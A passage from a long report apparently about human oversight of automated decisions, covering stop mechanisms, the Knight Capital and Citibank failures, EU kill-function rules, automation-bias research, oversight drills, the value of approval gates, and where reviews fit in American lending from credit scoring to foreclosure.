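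A narrow halt makes this easier. The servicer has stopped one kind of refusal, so approvals still go out. A halt can be too broad even when the danger is real. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a court blocked the order because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. Perez notes that the government soon issued a second order to the same effect, that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

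Before anyone repairs the software, somebody should copy its logs, settings, version number and the data it used. An engineer who reinstalls the program first may fix the fault but destroy the evidence of which borrowers it affected.

The servicer should write down its conditions for restarting early in the halt, before pressure builds to drop them. In January 2013, after two battery incidents, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 787. It let each aircraft fly again once the operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. According to Perez, the order set no date for the fleet's return and did not require the accident investigation to finish first.

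Before restarting, the servicer might have to show that the corrected calculation gives the right income on every file known to be wrong, and then on 300 other files chosen at random. If the true error rate were 1% or more, the calculation would get all 300 right less than 5% of the time. Staff would also have to clear the queue of old refusals. The head of default servicing and the head of compliance would both sign the restart by name, and neither should have done the repair.

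### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, shows what can happen without a plan for carrying out a halt. It describes a failure at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

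In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and no second person checked the installation because no written procedure required it. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. It reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted.

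Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped sending them once the full order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would send orders indefinitely.

The first warnings came at 8:01 on the morning of 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

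When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders in response. Senior staff soon saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm and couldn't stop an order. Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

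Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes and 4 million trades. By then it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on them. It later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. An escalation path that gives a team leader four hours would be useless at that speed, and even if a manager had answered within five minutes, about $50 million would already have been lost. Only an automatic limit could have stopped the server soon enough. Knight already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups. A simple comparison of outgoing and incoming orders would also have exposed the fault almost at once.

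A person could still have helped by acting on the emails before 9:30, or by disconnecting the servers at 9:35 without waiting for a diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, but it did not find that they lacked permission to do so. The case is therefore better evidence for agreeing on triggers in advance than for naming a person. Disconnecting the servers was also a less obvious choice that morning than it looks now. They normally carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting them would have let down customers whose orders were going through correctly.

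### The kill function in EU trading rules

EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to prepare for this kind of failure. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), such a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". Several other provisions correspond closely to what Knight lacked:

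| Knight in 2012 | The EU regulation |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation | A designated person reviews each material change beforehand |
| Staff ignored 97 emails | Monitoring systems raise an alert within five seconds |
| The monitoring screen could not stop orders | Software blocks orders that threaten the firm's risk limits |
| The old code repeated orders without end | After a set number of repeats the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on |
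| Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect | The firm has a policy for using the kill function and tests its emergency arrangements every year |

The match isn't perfect. Someone could have reviewed Knight's change beforehand, approved it, and still not have noticed the eighth server.

The regulation requires that compliance staff either have direct access to the kill function or can at all times contact the people who do, but it doesn't specify who those people must be. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control team that doesn't report to her must both monitor the trading as it happens. The firm must also test its emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach one another in time. These rules give someone other than the trader a way to stop the trading, which matters because she may believe her algorithm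 is about to recover.

*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets authority, ESMA, allows firms to combine several switches and procedures instead of using one button, as long as a single decision by the firm can withdraw all of its orders or any subset of them at once. To do this, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. The servicer would need a similar record to halt only the refusals that relied on overtime.

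The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to delete a firm's orders on request when the firm can't delete them itself. This gives the firm a second way to stop, one that works even when its own system is broken. The servicer's nearest equivalent is a direct line to the auctioneer.

A kill function cancels only unfilled orders. At Knight, it would have left every completed trade in place, along with billions of dollars in unwanted shares. The regulation therefore also requires a plan for the remaining positions and a way to shut the system down without disrupting the market.

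Rules like these don't guarantee that a firm knows who is in charge of its controls. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, examined a sample of trading firms under the British version of the regulation for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). According to the law firm Reed Smith, the weaknesses the regulator found included unclear ownership of trading controls and inconsistent records of testing.

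### Testing a stop in a drill

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm quickly that a stop button exists. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists with tests in which researchers record whether overseers notice errors and step in while monitoring a system for a set time. They warn that relying on a checklist can mean assuming that oversight is effective. Testing costs much more and requires people who can run such studies, and its results may not apply to other workplaces. They suggest using both, with a test where the checklist leaves doubt.

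A drill at the servicer can be simple. Somebody creates a file for a fictitious borrower whose recorded income includes last year's overtime and whose home is due to be auctioned the following Tuesday. A colleague telephones a clerk, posing as the borrower, and mentions that she has lost shifts. The organiser notes when the clerk places the hold, when each person on the escalation path answers and when the law firm confirms the postponement. If the deputy takes three hours and the table allows her two, the servicer has to change either the time limit or the deputy.

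In another drill, the organiser asks everyone on the escalation path not to answer, to check whether the law firm postpones the sale at noon on Monday. In a third, the head of default servicing orders a halt on a copy of the system, and her staff count the refusals that still go out after her order. The EU trading regulation requires firms to run stress tests at twice their busiest volume of the past six months, without affecting the live system. The servicer could likewise test what happens when forty alarms arrive in one afternoon.

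A few successful drills are weaker evidence that a stop works than they seem, because a stop that fails one time in four would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time. The servicer learns more from difficult drills, such as those held late on a Friday or with the deputy on leave, than from repeating an easy one. It should also run a new drill whenever it changes the software, the law firm or anyone on the path.

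Drills can cause losses if their test data stays in use afterwards. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. According to the SEC, the mistake cost almost $7.5 million. The servicer should make somebody responsible for deleting the drill's fictitious borrower before the lawyers act on the record and try to arrange a sale.

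## How well people catch errors and stop systems in practice

A drill tests a stop with a planted error. On an ordinary morning, an underwriter at the servicer reads her fortieth refusal, and the wrong income is one figure among thirty. She may miss it, notice it but approve the refusal anyway because her supervisor wants the queue cleared, or put a hold on the file an hour after the auction. The borrower loses her house in all three cases, but the remedies differ, since a clearer display of the payslips won't help an underwriter who is afraid of her supervisor.

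### Not noticing the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people act on a system's bad advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

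Wrong automated suggestions can make the people reviewing them much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

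In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 online participants chose among equally qualified job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. When its recommendations favoured one racial group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Another recent experiment, on lending, seems to contradict this result.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the other experiment, which came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if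 they chose well.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. They followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one.

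The grades still had an effect. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) leaves this out of its summary and reports only that people followed the two AIs equally, so a reader could easily conclude that they followed both blindly.

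Differences between the participants may explain the gap between the two experiments' results. Wilson's participants had little reason to prefer one candidate over another, so they seemed to lose nothing by following the advice. The European professionals had opinions about which applicants perform well and a financial stake in the result. In both experiments, however, the people reviewing a biased tool's output made more biased choices as a result.

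Participants' motives matter more generally. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their job. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. The survey lists one study twice and its subgroups of the nine add up to ten, but the pattern is plausible because people paid a few cents to guess whether a stranger will reoffend have little reason to think hard about it.

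Officials sometimes resist bad advice from an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) discusses research in which staff were more likely to depart from a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study in which some judges did better than an algorithm's recommendations when they departed from them. Other overrides lead to worse decisions. In another study the review covers, a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all helped predict when a judge would depart from the algorithm.

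The servicer most needs to know how many wrong refusals its underwriters would catch, but few of these studies measure that. Many instead measure how often people agree with the machine. An audit of a Spanish tool that rates the risk of domestic violence found that police accepted its rating 95% of the time. Officers could have reached that rate by correcting every wrong rating and changing no others, or they could have accepted many wrong ratings.

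### Noticing and not acting

Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and circle for another attempt, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable below a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. These pilots have good instruments, years of training, clear authority to go around and a written rule for when to do so.

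Some of the other 97% of crews may not have realised that their approach was unstable, so the figure doesn't prove that they all knew they were breaking the rule. But most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots who continue usually learn that continuing was fine. A go-around also uses fuel, delays passengers and carries some risk of its own. The head of default servicing gets similar feedback. She may never hear that a doubtful sale she allowed was wrong, but if she postpones a sound one, the investor complains the same week.

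Other people have the authority formally but not in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports that advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

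Loyalty to an employer, like a prohibition, can keep people from overriding a system. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from among the professionals in their experiment. The interviewees saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of what was fair. The sample was small, but the interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, which the servicer could easily provide.

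### Acting too late

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver could have braked at any time, but she was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and faulted Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers paid attention.

The driver's lapse also reflects a wider problem with asking people to monitor machines. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. That person has little to do for long periods, becomes less ready to step in the longer the machine works without trouble, and must then take over at the hardest moment.

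A review can also come too late because of how it is designed. The European Union paper notes that when staff check a sample of decisions after they have taken effect, they may discover harm only after it has happened, if at all. Even then, people outside the sample may get no help. The servicer's weekly recheck of 50 refusals can reveal a faulty calculation, but it helps a particular borrower only if somebody then traces her file before the auction.

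### Two mistakes at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

According to the federal district court's 2021 judgment, to make the interest payment, staff had to enter it in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting the principal required filling in three fields, but they filled in only one. An employee of a contractor entered the payment, a colleague checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but everyone expected some to leave, and the warning didn't give the amount.

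Any of three people could have stopped the payment with a click, but Citibank didn't discover the mistake until the next day. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and the district court ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, after Citibank had spent two years in court trying to undo the payment.

Because all three people shared a misunderstanding, the second and third approvals added almost no protection, and a fourth approver with the same belief wouldn't have helped. Comparing the total about to be sent with the $7.8 million that Revlon owed would have been a better check.

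On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order worth $444 billion. According to notices published in 2024 by two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

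A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. The staff who monitored trading were then slow to escalate the alerts they received. The regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

The trader failed to notice the error, and the monitoring staff acted too slowly. The trader still prevented most of the damage by cancelling the order when less than 1% of what reached the algorithm had been sold. An automatic limit that rejected the whole order would have prevented all of the damage. Like the servicer's underwriters, the trader was better placed to judge an unusual order than to spot a misplaced number in a long list.

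### What was missing when nobody stopped an AI system

Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He fixed his questions in advance and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them separately for each incident. Where the models disagreed, he settled the answer by rules he had also written down. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

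Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, roughly 80% of the total. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government bodies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 were cases in which somebody already had the means and the authority. The coding doesn't show whether those people failed to notice the harm or chose not to act. In the other 632, a stop was feasible but something was missing:

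| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

This supports the view that providing a stop button is often the easy part, at least where the harm isn't physical. It is less direct support for naming an employee, because Perez's category of missing authority includes gaps in public law, such as the lack of a duty on platforms to remove fabricated videos. A company can't fill those gaps by changing someone's job description.

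His coding rules also affect the totals. He did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was done as a stop. For example, a Californian shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one ran into a small child in 2016, but he coded the incident as one in which nobody stopped the system. He coded fabricated media as a legal gap, although he acknowledges that no reliable technical screen for it exists. Giving that fact more weight would move many of these cases into the technical column.

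The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. But two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He has no agreement figure for the split between authority and technology.

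The database has its own bias. Half of its incidents date from 2024 or later, and people report a deepfake of a politician more readily than a miscalculated income, so a servicer that quietly refused 900 borrowers might never appear in it.

### Rules that assume people can do this

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that the policies assumed people can reliably judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, an assumption the research did not support. He also argued that such policies do harm because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm.

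Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the system went live.

His conclusion about human ability may be too general, since experts doing familiar work seem to do better than the paid volunteers in many experiments. Even mediocre oversight can improve decisions. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted outcomes more accurately than people who didn't, though less accurately than the algorithm alone. But his proposal doesn't depend on these averages, because it only requires an agency to test its own overseers.

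The EDPS paper reaches a similar position by identifying twelve mistaken assumptions. Some concern the machine, such as the assumption that it will hand over control in unusual cases. Others concern the person, who may not know what to do, be in a fit state to do it, or want to. One of the paper's most useful points is that oversight can't make up for a defective system. The servicer would do better to calculate income from current wages than to hire people to catch the errors caused by using last year's.

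The paper also draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who argues that the person nearest the machine often takes the blame for failures they could barely control. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system's reputation by absorbing the blame, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from the stall that followed. The pilots made mistakes, but their employer had not adequately trained them to fly without automation in those conditions.

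Elish's argument is a serious objection to naming one person. The servicer could appoint the head of default servicing, send her 400 alerts a day, and blame her when a family loses its house. It would also be hard to establish afterwards whether she had used her own judgment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that proving automation bias requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which is often disputed where fairness is at stake. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

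The servicer can reduce this danger by recording how many alerts she received, what each one showed, how long she had, and whether anyone had told her to keep sales moving. If she had four minutes and a summary with the wrong income, the record would be evidence that the people who designed the process were at fault. Leaving the role unassigned wouldn't protect employees either, since the servicer could still blame the clerk who last handled the file.

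### What a gate is worth

An approval gate can be worthwhile even if the people who operate it miss many errors. Its average net value per case is

q·d·(A − B) − c − (1 − q)·f·h.

Here q is the share of cases that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong cases that the reviewer stops in time. A is the loss from an error that becomes irreversible, and B is the smaller loss from one stopped before then. Reviewing a case costs c. The reviewer also mistakenly holds a share f of the correct cases, and each of these holds causes a loss of h.

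The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose 2% of foreclosure files are wrong, a wrongful sale costs everyone involved $80,000, and correcting the file beforehand costs $2,000, so A − B is $78,000. A review costs $40, and the reviewer wrongly holds 5% of correct files. Each wrongful hold costs $500.

| | Errors stopped | A − B | Net value per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent review of foreclosures | 60% | $78,000 | $872 |
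| Very weak review of foreclosures | 5% | $78,000 | $14 |
| Competent review of a small, reversible decision | 60% | $200 | −$62 |

In the first row, the gate prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $78,000 = $936, and the review and false holds cost $64.50. The gate breaks even if the reviewer stops about 4% of errors.

The reviewer in the second row holds 5% of the wrong files and 5% of the correct ones, so she does no better than picking one file in twenty at random. The gate is still worth $14 only because any hold leads to a proper check and a wrongful sale is so expensive. The servicer could get the same benefit by checking a random 5% of files, and she would not have to review the rest.

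The detection rate d depends on whether the reviewer notices an error, acts on it, and acts in time. A reviewer who notices 80% of errors, acts on 80% of those, and is in time for 94% of the ones she acts on stops about 60% of all errors. If she acted on only 3% of the errors she noticed, d would be about 2%, and the gate would lose money even if she noticed every error. Training her to read payslips would then be a waste, and the servicer should instead find out why she doesn't act.

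The formula leaves out one effect that could make a gate harmful. If the team that maintains the software tests it less carefully because an underwriter will look at the results, q rises. In the first example, an increase from 2% to 5% would cancel the benefit of the gate, because the reviewer would miss 40% of the errors, and 40% of 5% is 2%, the original error rate without a reviewer.

The third row covers the argument against reviewing decisions in advance. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, compares such review to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues that human review before every decision gives up AI's main advantage, speed. He would rely on testing before launch, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it goes wrong, and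 review by a different AI model. He offers no data on how well these work, but the trade-off favours his approach for low-stakes, reversible decisions.

He accepts prior review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect a person, and foreclosure surely belongs in it. His argument is also about requiring approval beforehand, not about stopping a system. A circuit breaker still needs somebody to set its limits, notice when it should have tripped, and decide when the system may restart. A second AI model could be a good reviewer if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on last year's payslips, the second will approve the first's wrongful refusals, much as all three people who handled the Revlon payment let it through.

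### Strengthening a weak review

To keep screeners alert when real threats are rare, airport security software inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The European Union paper recommends this technique for overseers of automated decisions but gives no figures for how much it improves their performance.

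Seeded errors are useful even if they improve nothing, because they measure d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the servicer seeds a month's refusals with 50 wrong incomes and the underwriters catch 30. Its best estimate of d is 60%, with a plausible range of roughly 46% to 74%. The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, because an obvious error, such as an income of $9 million, would inflate the estimate. They also can't reveal how many errors there are of kinds the servicer has never thought of.

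Another remedy is to have the reviewer make her own judgment before she sees the machine's. An underwriter would work out the borrower's income from the payslips and record it before seeing the software's figure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar ways of slowing people down in a study of 199 participants. People who were slowed down relied on wrong advice less than those who received the AI's recommendation with an explanation, but they still relied on it too much. Participants also liked these designs least.

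Working out the income first takes longer, but if it doubled the cost of a review to $80 and raised detection from 60% to 70%, the gate in the first example would still gain another $116 per case. Two reviewers who can't see each other's answers offer a similar benefit at a similar cost. Separate reviews wouldn't have helped at Citibank, where each person would have reached the same wrong answer alone.

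Explanations don't reliably help people catch a system's errors. In a 2021 experiment described in the EDPS paper, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients with advice from a machine-learning system. They chose significantly less accurately when the advice was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation. The paper also cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance, particularly when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain by being right. The servicer should therefore show its underwriters the payslips as well as a sentence about why the software refused.

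Training may help, especially if it shows people the system's failures before they encounter them at work. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias in the University of Washington hiring experiment fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to detect unconscious associations. This effect was modest and measured in a single session, and it might fade within months.

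Workloads need limits because reviewers must have time to read each file. The EDPS paper calls for "appropriate and sufficient time" but doesn't give a number, and the right one probably differs between a mortgage file and a parking fine. The servicer can find its own limit by planting similar errors in the first and last hours of the day, and on quiet and busy days, to see when detection starts to fall. If its underwriters catch 65% of errors when they review 30 files a day and 35% when they review 60, doubling the load barely increases the number of errors each underwriter catches, while the share of wronged borrowers who get no help rises from 35% to 65%.

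## Credit and lending, from application to foreclosure

An underwriter who catches planted errors protects borrowers at only one of the points where software makes decisions about a loan. Before the invented borrower bought her house, a credit bureau (a company that collects data on how people repay their debts) had scored her, and a lender's software had approved her. After she missed payments, other programs reported the missed payments to the bureau, scheduled collection calls and moved her file towards foreclosure. Each step becomes final at a different time, and a different person could stop it. The table describes American practice, though some details depend on state law.

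| Step | What can be reversed, and for how long | Who could stop it | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score, at any time, but not decisions lenders have already made with it | Dispute staff at the credit bureau | Appeal |
| Refusal | The refusal, at any time, but not a house purchase that has fallen through | An underwriter | Approval gate if the applicant faces a deadline, otherwise appeal |
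| Credit reporting | The entry, while it remains on file, but not refusals it has already caused | The lender's credit reporting manager | Veto window before each monthly file, then appeal |
| Collections | A call schedule, the same day; a court judgment, with difficulty | The collections manager, or the outside agency's | Veto window for calls and letters, approval gate before a lawsuit |
| Repossession | The seizure, until the lender sells the car, but not the loss of a job in the meantime | The manager who instructs the towing company | Approval gate just before the tow |
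| Foreclosure | Almost everything except legal costs, until the auction | The head of default servicing | Approval gates before the first filing and before the sale |

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

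The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

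The Court didn't define how much reliance counts as strong. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who scores below 50, and a clerk signs each refusal letter. The clerk is a human in the loop by most definitions, but she signs after the score has already determined the outcome.

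A bank can give an underwriter a say before the decision is made by providing evidence besides the score, such as bank statements and rent payment records, and real freedom to approve people with low scores. It can also check whether she uses that freedom. A bank that approves three of every thousand applicants below the cutoff will struggle to argue that its underwriters make the decisions. Approving 150 would make the argument much stronger, though it wouldn't show that the underwriters chose the right applicants.

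Otherwise the credit bureau needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must offer human intervention itself, and the person who intervenes must be able to correct the score. An applicant with a wrong score may then need two people, because someone at the bureau can correct the score but only someone at the bank can hold the refusal in the meantime.

A second case, C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned what the applicant can find out. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough, but telling her how far different data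 would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

Such an explanation could help the invented borrower a great deal. If the servicer's letter told her that she would have qualified with a monthly income $300 lower, she would probably realise at once that the software had counted her overtime. But people generally have to ask for the explanation, usually after they have been refused, and a dispute over trade secrets can take years. The judgment strengthens an appeal but doesn't bring it forward. A lender can do better by using its contract with the bureau to require that the underwriter get the same explanation before she signs.

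### A refusal with a deadline

American law relies on the adverse action notice, a letter explaining why a lender turned someone down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. If it used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If she disputes one, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate.

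Suppose a woman agrees to buy a house and applies for a mortgage on 1 May. Her contract with the seller requires her to have a loan by 5 June. The lender's software rejects her application because her credit report includes a stranger's unpaid debt, and the notice arrives on 31 May, within the legal limit. She disputes the debt the next day. The credit bureau has until 1 July to answer, but on 6 June the seller accepts another offer. When the bureau removes the debt, she can get a mortgage but not that house, and she may also have lost her deposit and the cost of the survey.

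The notice is still worth having. It costs the lender very little, reaches everyone the lender refuses, and helps applicants and regulators detect discrimination. Without it, she might never have discovered the stranger's debt. But it doesn't require the lender to wait for the bureau's answer or the seller to keep the house off the market.

The same Act requires an earlier warning for jobs. An employer who intends to reject someone because of a background report must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so she can point out a mistake while the job is still open. Congress didn't extend this requirement to credit, and it would probably do little good for most loans. If a shop wrongly refuses someone a credit card, she can usually apply elsewhere the next day.

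The lender could limit holds for underwriter review to refusals where the applicant has a deadline and the reason could be a data error. Suppose a review costs $40 and catches 60% of wrongful refusals, and a collapsed house purchase costs the applicant $10,000. Ignoring the cost of delaying correct refusals, review saves more than it costs if at least 0.7% of the held refusals are wrong. If a wrongful credit card refusal costs the applicant $50, review costs more than it saves even if every refusal is wrong, so an appeal is enough.

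The underwriter can review a refusal by phoning the home buyer to ask whether the debt is theirs. If the buyer says no, the underwriter asks for proof and puts the refusal on hold. The call can change the outcome only if the lender is willing to decide on evidence that the credit bureau hasn't yet confirmed. Otherwise, the buyer just learns of the refusal a few days earlier.

### How a missed payment spreads

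After making a loan, the lender usually sends the credit bureaus a monthly file showing who has paid. A late payment can stay on a credit report for up to seven years. The lender can correct a wrong entry in its next file. By then, a landlord may have turned the borrower away and another bank may have charged her a higher rate, and neither will normally hear of the correction.

The entries often depend on dates that someone typed in. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement with Wells Fargo, describes how the bank sometimes recorded the wrong start date for an agreed delay in car loan payments, or left it out. As a result, it charged late fees totalling $26.5 million to more than 688,000 accounts. A bank can refund these fees, which averaged about $39 per account, but a refund won't undo the harm if a lender's system also reports such borrowers as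 late.

A manager can't read a million entries each month, but she can have software compare this month's file with the last one and hold any group of accounts that has suddenly become late, such as everyone whose payment delay began on the same day. The other accounts go out on time. A borrower who disputes an entry that only she knows to be wrong still needs a way to appeal.

### Collections and repossession

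Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), the vendor survey of 230 American banking professionals mentioned earlier, asked where AI brings the highest risk of customer harm or regulatory exposure. About 35% chose collections and recovery, and 25% chose credit risk and underwriting. The 10-point gap is 23 people, only just more than chance might produce in a random sample of that size. The question also combined two risks, so some respondents may have been thinking about fines rather than customers. When asked about AI agents working with too little human control, slightly more respondents chose lending (33%) than collections (30%).

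Wolters Kluwer's explanation is plausible even if the ranking is rough. A refused applicant gets a notice with reasons, but a debtor may get nothing comparable when software decides how often to call her or offers her a worse settlement than it offers others. She is also less likely to complain because she knows she owes the money.

Most collection activity is easy to stop but hard to undo. A call can frighten a borrower into paying a credit card bill with her rent money, and in some states even a small payment on an old debt restarts the time limit for suing over it. The software should have a fixed limit on how often it contacts each person, and a manager should be able to pause contact with everyone in a group. A person needs to approve any lawsuit before it is filed, because many borrowers never respond to the court papers, and the creditor then wins by default and may be able to take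 money from their wages.

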